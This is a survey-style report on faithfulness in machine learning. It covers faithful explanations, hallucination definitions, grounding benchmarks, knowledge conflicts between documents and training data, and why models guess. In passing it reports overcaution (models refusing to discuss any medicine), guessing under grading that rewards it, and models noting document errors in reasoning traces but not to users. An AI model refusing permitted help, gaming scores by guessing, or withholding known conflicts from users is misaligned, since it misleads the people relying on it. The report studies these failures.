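# Faithfulness of model predictions and explanations to training data and input features

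## What a prediction or an explanation can be faithful to

A machine-learning model is a computer program that turns an input into an output. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large collection of examples, called the training data. Features are the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table about loan applicants. A prediction is whatever the model outputs for an input, whether a label, a number or a page of text, and it need not be about the future. An explanation states why the model gave that prediction. It may consist of scores for the features, a selection of features, a list of training examples, or a sentence in ordinary language.

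A prediction and an explanation can each be checked against the input and against the training data. For example, a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might label a review containing the word "awesome" as positive. That label may or may not agree with the review, and it may or may not agree with the labels on similar reviews in the training data. Someone might then explain that the model chose "positive" because of the word "awesome", or because of three very similar reviews in its training data. This explanation can be false even if the label is right.

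| What one checks | Against what | What agreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The input | The output fits what the input contains |
| Prediction | The training data | The output fits what the training examples contain |
| Explanation | The model's use of its features | The features in the explanation really produced the output, to the degree stated |
| Explanation | The model's use of its training examples | The examples in the explanation really shaped the output, to the degree stated |

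A prediction can agree with its input and its training data and still be false, because documents contain errors and collections of web pages become outdated. Factual correctness, which the table omits, therefore needs its own term. So does plausibility, which is how convincing people find an answer or explanation.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses one notation for both kinds of explanation. An input is a list of features x₁ to x_d, the training data are n examples, and the trained model is a function f with output f(x). Feature attribution scores each feature's contribution to that output as φᵢ(x), and data attribution scores each training example's contribution as ψⱼ(x). A full account of one prediction could include both sets of scores, because features affect the output when the model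 runs, while training examples affect it through the parameters learned earlier.

### Faithful explanations

The usual definition of a faithful explanation comes from natural language processing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". "Reasoning process" here means whatever computation led from input to output, whether or not it resembles thought. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) uses the same wording but acknowledges that it is loose, because researchers have no agreed formal version and tend to define faithfulness by whichever test they run.

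The definition does require an explanation to concern what the model uses. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models encoded the tense and number of words although neither had any bearing on the task. Finding information inside a model therefore does not prove that it affected the answer. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make the causal requirement explicit by restating faithfulness as an accurate attribution of causality to the model. On this reading, "because of the word 'awesome'" is faithful only if that word helped cause the prediction.

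Lyu and colleagues treat "fidelity" as a synonym of faithfulness, and *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, uses it in much the same sense. Others use it more narrowly. They fit a simple model, called a surrogate, to the outputs of the complicated one, and by fidelity they mean how closely the two agree. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines this exactly, using a loss that falls as fidelity rises. The loss is the average of (g(X) − f(X))² over a chosen distribution of inputs X, where f(x) is the probability that the original model gives to a class and g(x) is the surrogate's probability.

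From here on, fidelity has only this narrow sense. It is weaker than faithfulness because two programs can agree on every output but work differently, as Lyu and colleagues illustrate with sorting algorithms. High fidelity also doesn't guarantee that a surrogate is right about the data. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found surrogates that closely imitated a neural network but, in several cases, predicted worse than a plain linear model trained directly on the data.

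"Attribution" also has two uses. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them. Suppose a language model is asked for the moon's diameter and answers 3,475 kilometres. An encyclopedia page with that figure corroborates the answer, even if the page was never in the training data. A training document contributed to the answer if it influenced the model to produce it, even if the document has little to do with the moon. Below, attribution always means dividing credit for a prediction among features or training examples. A training example is a supporting example if its text states or implies the predicted fact. It is an influential example if removing or adding it would change the prediction, so the supporting and influential examples for a prediction can be different documents.

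Even a faithful explanation may be of little use to its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg study models in which a selector highlights some words of a text and a predictor receives only those words. Researchers had accepted the highlights as faithful by construction, since no other word reaches the predictor. But the selector could, in principle, encode the class in the position of the highlights, early in the text for one class and late for another, and the predictor could use the position and ignore the words. To test whether the pattern of highlights carries such information, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier on the pattern alone. On a set of news articles with four topics, it scored between 35 and 42 per cent for the three systems they tried, against 25 for random guessing. They note that this does not prove that the predictor uses the signal. It does show that nothing in the design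 rules this out, so a reader who takes the highlighted words at face value could be badly misled even when the highlights accurately record which words the predictor received.

Another worry is that strict faithfulness may be out of reach. An explanation that people can read is far smaller than the model, so it loses information, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that for some inputs it will misrepresent what the model does. A determined critic can then find a counterexample to any method, and researchers who ask only whether a method is faithful will produce little besides refutations. But an explanation can leave out detail and still be true. For example, "the model ignored the second paragraph" is short and may be exactly right. The argument has more force against a method that must produce a small set of scores for every input.

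Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or reliable only within one neighbourhood of similar inputs. This seems sensible, but it requires a scale, which they left to others to develop. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. Eighteen of these groups directly concern whether an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, and there is no accepted way to choose among them. Few metrics of any kind come with a threshold for a good score.

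### Why agreement with people shows only plausibility

Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility, which can differ greatly from its faithfulness. Lyu and colleagues give two extreme examples. A printout of all the model's parameters would be a perfectly faithful explanation but would convince nobody. A list of the words people say they would rely on themselves, presented as an explanation of the model's behaviour, would be highly plausible but would have nothing to do with the model.

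Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction.

Their argument against human judges is short. If people understood the model well enough to tell whether an explanation of it was faithful, they would not need the explanation. The same goes for answer keys that people prepare in advance, in which annotators mark the words that justify the correct label. Such a key records what the model should have relied on. A faithful explanation of a mistaken prediction ought to disagree with it. (There is an exception, which experimenters exploit: where they have built the cause of the model's behaviour in themselves, they do know the answer.)

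An explanation can help people with their work without being faithful, as an invented case from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. A system colours words in a text, supposedly to show which ones mattered to a model's prediction. It colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon trust the model more when the colouring looks sensible, and their decisions improve, even though every explanation is false by design. They benefit because the look of the explanation correlates with the model's accuracy, and any such correlation would help them.

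An odd-looking explanation is no easier to interpret. Suppose an explanation says that the film-review model relied on "the" and "a". Either the model does rely on such words, perhaps because of some accident in its training data, or it relies on "awesome" and the explanation is wrong. We can't tell which from the explanation alone. Dembinsky and colleagues set out the four combinations of a sound or flawed model with a sound or flawed explanation, and find that a viewer who judges by how the explanation looks reaches a correct conclusion in only one of them. Truthful explanations of a model that works in an implausible way are the ones we would most want to have, but Dembinsky and colleagues also point out that these explanations score low on tests against human answer keys.

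However, in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), the explanations that OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rated as more plausible also tended to do better on one measure of faithfulness, on two datasets. The sample was small, and the paper urges caution. Even if the correlation were solid, finding it would require measuring faithfulness separately, and it might not hold for the next model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which people often found a language model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even though the answer was wrong.

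### Faithful predictions

The literature on predictions mostly discusses failures of faithfulness, which it calls hallucinations, a term that has had several meanings. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, applied it to summaries that go beyond the document. One of their models summarised an article about the London mayoral race and added the year, 2016, which was correct but not in the article. This is a factual hallucination by their definition.

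Large language models often answer without a source document, so the definition needed a second source to compare output with. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for such models, uses the training data. It defines an intrinsic hallucination as output that is not consistent with the input, and an extrinsic hallucination as output that is not consistent with the training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes. Maynez and colleagues had used "extrinsic" for content absent from the document, so the term has a different meaning in the older papers. Factual correctness is a separate matter, because judging it requires an authority outside the model and its data.

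In an example from Bang and colleagues, a model's training data end in September 2023. Asked when the latest Summer Olympics took place, the model answers that they were in Tokyo, from 23 July to 8 August 2021. By the end of 2024 this is wrong, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer. Bang and colleagues do not count the answer as a hallucination, because it is faithful to the training data and matches everything the model could have learned about past Games.

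If the model had answered "Cape Town", the answer would have been an extrinsic hallucination, because Cape Town has never hosted the Games and the answer conflicts with both the training data and the facts. Bang and colleagues also describe the reverse of the Tokyo case, in which a true answer is a hallucination. A user supplies a document that says the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers "Paris", which is true but is an intrinsic hallucination because the question was about the document.

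The distinction matters when fixing a model's errors. A model that declines to answer when its confidence is low will hallucinate less, but it still needs newer information, for instance from a search at the time of the question, to answer that the Games have moved on to Paris. The definition also sets a low bar, because Bang and colleagues don't count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, and a large web crawl supports many false statements. Checking a statement is hard too, since the relevant passage could be anywhere in the data.

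Other surveys define hallucination partly or wholly by factual accuracy. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, use "faithfulness hallucination" for output that departs from the user's input or contradicts itself, and "factuality hallucination" for output that conflicts with verifiable facts about the world or cannot be confirmed by them. They argue that categories made for summaries and translations no longer fit, because language models are general-purpose systems that people use for open-ended questions, and the models' errors are mostly factual. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, also define hallucination as fluent content that is factually inaccurate or lacks external evidence.

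This usage is more natural for a person who wants to know where the last Games were, because "Tokyo" doesn't help them, whatever the training data contained. It is less useful for finding out what went wrong, because it groups "Tokyo" with "Cape Town", although the first answer reflects old data and the second a failure to reproduce the data. Bang and colleagues' usage separates the two, so this report follows it.

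Much of the dispute goes away once people name their source of truth. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is shown a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked for his address, the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. A researcher who works on summarization might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues ask test designers to specify which source counts as true, how much of it the model can see, and which source prevails when two conflict.

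## Whether an answer keeps to the input it was given

It is easy to check a one-word label against a film review. A page of text is harder to check because the source document may support some of its statements, contradict others and not address the rest. Researchers therefore split the answer into pieces and check each one.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A language model or a human annotator breaks the answer into claims, each short enough to be true or false on its own. A judge, usually another language model, then compares each claim with the source. The source entails a claim if anyone who accepts the source must also accept the claim. Otherwise, the source either contradicts the claim or leaves it open. The supported share is the fraction of claims that the source entails.

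Suppose the source is a short notice stating that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 and carries trains and cars. Asked to describe the bridge from this notice, a model answers that it opened in 1932, that no trains cross it, and that its arch spans 503 metres. The notice supports the opening date and contradicts the claim about trains. The length of the arch is correct, but nothing in the notice entails it, so the answer's score depends on how the test treats true claims that the source doesn't support.

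| Treatment of the true but unsupported claim | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as an error | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Leave it out | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Count it as correct, because it is true | 2 of 3 | 67% |

Only the top row measures agreement with the source alone. The bottom row also measures factual correctness, so a model could raise its score by adding true facts from memory. The score also depends on how the answer is split into claims. If the model had written "it carries cars but no trains", one annotator might count a single false claim, and another might count a true claim and a false one. Under the strict rule, the first count would give a score of 33 per cent and the second 50 per cent.

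Many tests instead pass or fail the response as a whole. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses RAGTruth, a collection in which human annotators marked every passage of a response that conflicts with the source or lacks support in it. A response fails if it contains one marked passage, even a true one. Without the mistake about trains, the description of the bridge would still fail because of the 503 metres.

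A model's failure rate can be much higher per response than per claim. If each claim independently had a 2 per cent chance of lacking support, about 33 per cent of responses with twenty claims would contain at least one unsupported claim (1 minus 0.98 to the twentieth power). The model's hallucination rate could therefore be 2 per cent if measured by claim or 33 per cent if measured by response.

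A model can also score well by writing very little, since a single safe claim has a supported share of 100 per cent. LongWiki, a test of long answers from Bang and colleagues, discourages this with a quota for supported claims. It checks claims against Wikipedia, which stands in for the training data, but the method would work with any source. Agnimo and colleagues use a quota of 32, and the score is the harmonic mean of the supported share and the number of supported claims divided by 32. An answer with one supported claim and nothing else scores about 0.06, the harmonic mean of 1 and 1/32.

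### Current scores and the judges behind them

A model can also keep to a source by copying from it. If asked which of two pension plans suits a certain reader, it could reply with three paragraphs from the brochure. Every claim would be supported, but the question would remain unanswered. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a test from Google, deals with this in two phases. Judge models first disqualify responses that do not fulfil the request, even if they are factually correct (Google DeepMind, 2024), and then pass the remaining ones only if the document fully supports them.

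The test has 1,719 prompts from fields such as medicine, law and finance, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Gemini 2.0 Flash led the early results with 83.6 per cent, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page later listed a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8 per cent.

Google has since replaced the judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 74.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the second version of the test. The preview and the later model may differ somewhat, but the change of judges probably explains more of the gap of more than 13 points. GPT-5 scored 69.6, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0 and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1. By March 2026 GPT-5.2 led with 76.17 per cent, as Doroshenko reported in a newsletter. All these models now have successors.

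Newer models do not always do better here. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13 points on a companion test of factual questions answered from memory, but scored 5 points lower on documents, a gap larger than the margins of error. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0, almost 20 points below GPT-5. Keeping to a document seems to be partly a separate skill from knowing facts, or at least one that a model can lose when its developer improves something else.

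Two studies have compared automatic judges with people. In *FaithBench*, human experts labelled the errors in summaries by ten language models, and most automatic detectors were right only about half the time, no better than chance on a yes-or-no question. But the collection consists of summaries on which popular detectors had disagreed, so the figure describes hard cases, not ordinary ones. On Cheng and colleagues' test of questions about images, human annotators agreed with the judge 63 per cent of the time when it reported a contradiction.

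A biased judge can even create a finding. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) gave models short structured facts, some true and some altered, to turn into prose. The study used Kimi K3 as its main judge because it agreed best with human annotators. Kimi K3 rated texts from altered facts only 0.05 points lower than texts from true facts, on a scale from 1 to 5. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, the difference was three to four times as large.

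A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer keeps to the source, though measuring it would take less work than checking the answer against the source. Agnimo and colleagues tried 46 measures of uncertainty on three small open models and found that the link with hallucination varied widely and was often weak. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, report that methods that sample several answers and look for disagreement generally fail on intrinsic hallucinations, which are departures from the input. This makes sense if the model is replacing the document with something it learned well, because it may then give the same unfaithful answer every time.

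### Documents altered on purpose

When the document and the training data agree, a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model followed. In an example from Hajji and colleagues, a passage states that Google was founded in 1998, but a model could give that year without reading the passage. If an experimenter changes the year in the passage to 2001, the answer "2001" is faithful to the passage, while "1998" is true but unfaithful. Researchers call this disagreement between the passage and the training data a knowledge conflict. They call what the model learned in training parametric knowledge, because the model's parameters store it.

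*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) measures accuracy on the supplied document separately from how the model responds when the decisive evidence in that document changes. *FIDES* (2026), which concerns systems that search for passages before answering, gives another reason to edit a fixed passage. When such a system answers wrongly in ordinary use, the search may have found nothing useful. Putting the passage in the prompt rules out that explanation.

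*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this kind. It took about a thousand multiple-choice questions from school science and used a language model to write several paragraphs supporting a wrong answer to each. The passage had to support only that answer, so one arguing that wood is magnetic, for example, could not also mention that wood floats. The instructions limited the models being tested to the information in the passage.

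GPT-4o answered 96.3 per cent of the questions correctly with no passage. With the altered passages, it gave the answer they supported only 47.5 per cent of the time, whereas people scored 95 per cent on a sample. The two GPT-4o figures use different answer keys, so the lower score means that the model often failed to follow the passage, not that it became worse at science. If it replied that wood floats, the answer was marked wrong even though it is true.

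Newer experiments suggest the opposite. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, many about films and books, each preceded by a false sentence. For instance, a model read that David Nutter directed the film *Supercock* (it was Gus Trikonis) and then had to name the director. In a second version, the model answered the question before seeing the false sentence. In a third, used on 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

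| Model | False sentence first | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The percentages show how often each model gave the false answer. When instructed to use only the document, all five models gave it on essentially every question. For the three commercial models, this instruction raised that rate by around 90 points, a larger effect than any other in the study. In the second version, Claude gave up its own answer more often when the subject was obscure (95 per cent) than when it was famous (72 per cent).

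The high figures in the first column may partly reflect gaps in the models' knowledge. Without any document, the models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly, and where a model had no good answer of its own, the false sentence had little to override. But such gaps do not explain the whole effect, because in a variant where the prompt quoted the model's earlier answer, GPT-5.5 still adopted the false answer on 98 per cent of the questions it had originally got right.

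In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models, using only multiple-choice questions that the models reliably answer correctly without a document. When given false encyclopedia-style documents on psychology, economics and health, the models chose the document's answer in most cases. The exception among the question sets was FaithEval, whose passages the models followed least often.

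So the model's age does not fully explain GPT-4o's 47.5 per cent. FaithEval contradicts facts taught in school, and a false claim about the director of an obscure film is much easier to accept. The way experimenters write the false passage may also matter. Jeripity Venkata compares an earlier study that swapped one name for another in an existing text, where models kept their learned answer about 47 per cent of the time, with one that used freshly written passages, where they followed the document about 96 per cent of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the swapped name, which leaves a text that no longer fits together. This is plausible, but the new experiments did not vary how well the text fits together.

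### When the evidence is missing or contradicts itself

A faithful model should also indicate when a document does not contain the answer. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, test this by asking each question twice, once with a passage that contains the decisive evidence and once with nearly the same passage with that evidence removed. The prompt requires the model to answer only from the passage or reply that it does not know. A model passes the strict version of the test on a question only if it answers correctly with the evidence and abstains without it.

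Comparing the pairs reveals failures that a single score would hide. When Qwen3.6-27B reasoned in writing before answering, it was right on 81 per cent of questions with the evidence present. But it also answered 57 per cent of them with the evidence missing, and it passed the strict test on only 34 per cent. With written reasoning turned off, it was right slightly less often but passed the strict test on 55 per cent. Reasoning does not always hurt, though. The best strict score among the 39 open models, 64 per cent, came from a smaller Qwen model with reasoning turned on.

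Thirty-five of the 39 models erred mainly by answering when they should have abstained. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, since procedures that reward correct answers often count "I don't know" as a mistake. They also found that every model sometimes gave the correct answer without the evidence, and that in most families the larger models did so more often. Such an answer breaks the instruction even if a reader might welcome it, and the model could just as easily have supplied an outdated fact.

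Some of the pairs have altered facts, and the open models followed the altered text much less often than the models in Jeripity Venkata's study followed theirs. Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning answered 90 per cent of the questions correctly from original passages, but when a passage supported an altered answer, it gave that answer only 54 per cent of the time. It abstained on 4 per cent and gave some other answer, perhaps the true one, on the remaining 42 per cent or so. This is far below the near-total compliance with a single false sentence, which is a good reason not to quote one figure for how often models follow documents.

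Training can make a model appear to check whether its input supports an answer when it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on answerable questions that required several facts and unanswerable ones that required a single fact. The model learned to answer or refuse according to the type of question. It answered 63 per cent of the several-fact questions when the evidence was missing, and refused 62 per cent of the single-fact questions when the evidence was there. Training on matched pairs raised its strict score on the several-fact questions from 30 to 61 per cent.

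Documents that contradict themselves cause a different problem for claim-by-claim checking. If one paragraph gives 1998 and another gives 2001, a judge can find support for either year, so both answers pass. Ming and colleagues created such cases by joining an original passage to an altered one, and accepted only the answer "conflict". The GPT-4 models averaged 89 per cent accuracy on these cases and the small Phi-3 models 6 per cent. But the instruction to watch for conflicts lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on passages without conflicts from 90 to 85 per cent.

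### Whether to follow a document that seems false

Hajji and colleagues take the strict view that a model must keep to its input even when the input contradicts what it learned in training. There is a good case for this, since a historian who asks for a summary of a forged letter needs to know what the forger wrote, and a model that corrects the letter without saying so makes the summary useless. The model may also be wrong, because people often supply a document because it is newer than the training data.

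Luo and colleagues consider a user who does not know that a document is wrong. If the user asks the model to turn it into an official health leaflet, a perfectly faithful leaflet will pass the error on to readers who never saw the original and assume that somebody checked it. On this view, a model that could have recognised the mistake is not excused by having kept to the source.

Bang and colleagues leave the choice between following instructions and stating facts to the application. That is sensible, and Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that the commercial models can do either when told. But the user with the bad leaflet doesn't know there is a choice, and so depends on the default, which was to follow the document.

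Luo and colleagues propose that the model should disclose the conflict, whichever side it takes. In their multiple-choice experiment, only about a third of responses did so. Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its final answer, than in the explanation they gave the user. Models also disclosed the conflict less often when the false document was more plausible. In tasks such as writing a leaflet, they did so nearly always for the least plausible documents but only about 25 per cent of the time for the most plausible. The models themselves rated plausibility, so human experts might rank the documents differently. Still, the errors that models failed to mention were the ones that a user would probably miss too.

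Disclosure seems the best default wherever the format has room for it, because readers get both the document's content and a reason to doubt it. It will bring some false alarms, since Luo and colleagues found that models occasionally objected to documents written to support the correct answer. Some of the scoring methods above also penalize disclosure. For example, in the reply "The document gives 2001, but Google was founded in 1998," the second half counts as an error under the strict supported share because the source contradicts it, and under the rule for RAGTruth that half alone could fail the whole response. The reply would pass FaithEval, which only checks whether the document's answer appears. A test meant to reward disclosure has to separate what an answer attributes to the document from what the model adds itself, and apply the entailment check only to the claims about the document.

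## Whether an answer keeps to the facts in the training data

When a question comes without a document, a model's answer can be judged only against the training data. This is rarely possible to do directly, because most developers keep their training data secret and the data are too large for anyone to read. The data also contain contradictions, so someone who finds a passage that supports an answer may have missed many more that support the opposite.

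Researchers have four ways around this. They can write questions from a source that almost every developer uses, usually Wikipedia, and assume that the model has seen it. They can ask about invented things, which no training data describe. They can study models whose developers have published the training data and search the data for the fact, though this does not identify the documents that caused the answer. Or they can insert made-up facts into the data a known number of times, train a model on the data, and ask it about those facts.

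Tests that use Wikipedia questions or invented names work on any model, including commercial ones, but researchers have to guess what the training data contained. They don't have to guess when the data is open or they have inserted the facts themselves, but these methods limit them to smaller models. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained the models in *Hubble* on up to 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3.

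### Three tests of extrinsic hallucination

HalluLens, the set of tests from Bang and colleagues, uses Wikipedia for two new tasks and invented names for the third.

In PreciseWikiQA, a language model writes 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. It writes new ones for every run so that developers cannot train on them. The pages range from obscure to central, judged by how other pages link to them, because a well-connected topic probably appears more often in the training data. The model being tested fails a question if it answers wrongly. Declining to answer also counts as a failure, because the test assumes that the model was trained on the page.

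LongWiki tests long answers and scores them by supported share and quota. Each of its 250 prompts requires an answer of at least a paragraph, for example on the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. The prompts come from the better-connected half of the pages. The judge uses only Wikipedia, because checking answers with a web search would measure whether they are up to date rather than whether they keep to the training data.

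NonExistentRefusal tests how models respond to prompts about things that do not exist. Some names mix parts of real ones, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", and others are for businesses, events and products that language models were prompted to make up. A model fails if its response treats the thing as real.

| Model | PreciseWikiQA: declined | PreciseWikiQA: wrong when it answered | PreciseWikiQA: correct overall | LongWiki score | Treated an invented thing as real |
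|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 53% | 76% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 32% | 62% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 50% | 40% | 60% | 41% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 56% | 19% | 59% | 37% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 81% | 17% | 46% | 86% |

No model in the table is best at everything. Out of every 100 short questions, GPT-4o answered about 53 correctly and 43 wrongly, while the largest Llama model answered 32 correctly and only 12 wrongly. Which is preferable depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

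The tests also don't fully match their own definition of hallucination. PreciseWikiQA marks an answer wrong whenever it disagrees with the Wikipedia page, even if other training data supports the answer and it is therefore not a hallucination. Agnimo and colleagues point out that the score on invented names measures failure to abstain and does not directly identify fabricated statements. A model can also pass for an irrelevant reason. The Gemma models appeared perfectly cautious about invented medicines because they refused to discuss any medicine, including real ones.

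### Recall and abstention in 2026

The models in the table date from 2024, and newer ones do much better on a similar test. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer does not lower the score. The company defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right. The company has no access to the training data either, so it compares answers with the facts.

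In December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79 per cent of answers right and a net score of 67. It gets about 12 per cent wrong, and declines or only partly answers the remaining 9 per cent. By the company's definition, its hallucination rate is roughly 57 per cent, even though it is the most reliable model on the list. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4 per cent, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8 per cent. A low rate means that a model usually declines when it would have been wrong, which is possible even if it has little factual knowledge.

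When the test appeared in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Gemini 3 Pro Preview then took the lead with a score of 13. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that it answered 54 per cent of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88 per cent, so it answered about 40 per cent of the questions wrongly and rarely declined. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, so the improvement is larger than the rise in scores.

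### The bound from facts seen only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation of why models guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. This variation is probably why Hajji and colleagues found that methods that sample several answers do work on extrinsic hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that training would produce such errors even if every statement in the data were true.

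Their theorem concerns base models, which come out of the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It connects writing true statements with a simpler task, telling true statements from false ones. Suppose someone mixes true statements from the training source with an equal number of random false ones. A language model can sort them, because it gives every statement a probability. Let |V| be the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible but false ones, and count a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|. Then

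err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_sort is its error rate at sorting. The miscalibration term δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training source give to the statements above the threshold.

The inequality holds because both kinds of sorting mistake lead to false output. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. If it rejects a true one, it gives too little probability to a statement in the source. A calibrated model has to spread the missing probability over other statements below the threshold, nearly all of which are false.

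Birthdays are the worst case. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects names with dates. For a person whom the data never mention, a model can only guess. To estimate how common such people are, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. If 20 per cent of the statements read so far are the only ones about their subject, then about 20 per cent of the next statements will concern somebody new. They call the first figure the singleton rate, sr. With N training statements, the bound for birthdays is, with probability at least 99 per cent,

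err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose the data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's date, perhaps in an obituary, so the singleton rate is 20 per cent. The second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half. If the model is perfectly calibrated and users ask about people as often as the data mention them, at least 18 per cent of its answers will be false. With only one million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to almost 12 points, and the minimum share of false answers falls to about 8 per cent.

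The number of people mentioned once is used to estimate how many people the data leave out, but these people are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. Since the theorem assumes error-free data, the data do not support any false date the model predicts, so the bound covers extrinsic hallucination in the sense used here.

The argument by Kalai and colleagues depends mostly on the model being calibrated. They justify this from the usual training objective, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the training text. If scaling all the model's probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve its score on that objective, training has not finished. They also reprint measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training and less so after reinforcement learning.

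They therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answers questions using only a list of stored answers and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. The program is badly calibrated by their definition, but this would not bother users.

### Tests that reward guessing

Even if later training can remove these errors, many survive it, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Even a blind guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine used this kind of grading.

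Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With a target of 90 per cent, a mistake loses 9 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should decline. The net score from Artificial Analysis deducts one point, which corresponds to a target of 50 per cent. Kalai and colleagues want such penalties in the main tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning. They expect a few separate hallucination tests to change little while every other leaderboard rewards guessing.

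The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that guessing raises a model's expected score. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under the two kinds of grading and compare them. Gemini's hallucination rate fell from 88 to 4 per cent within about a year, though on a somewhat different set of questions. This supports their view that guessing is not inevitable, but it does not show that a change in grading caused the fall.

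This account still applies to models that can search. A model that can look up a birthday has no need to guess it, and Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucination. But a search can fail to find the answer, and under right-or-wrong grading the model then still does best by guessing.

### Objections to the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation by training very simple models, which choose each word based only on the one before, on facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false output rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. It did not reach 100 per cent because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose.

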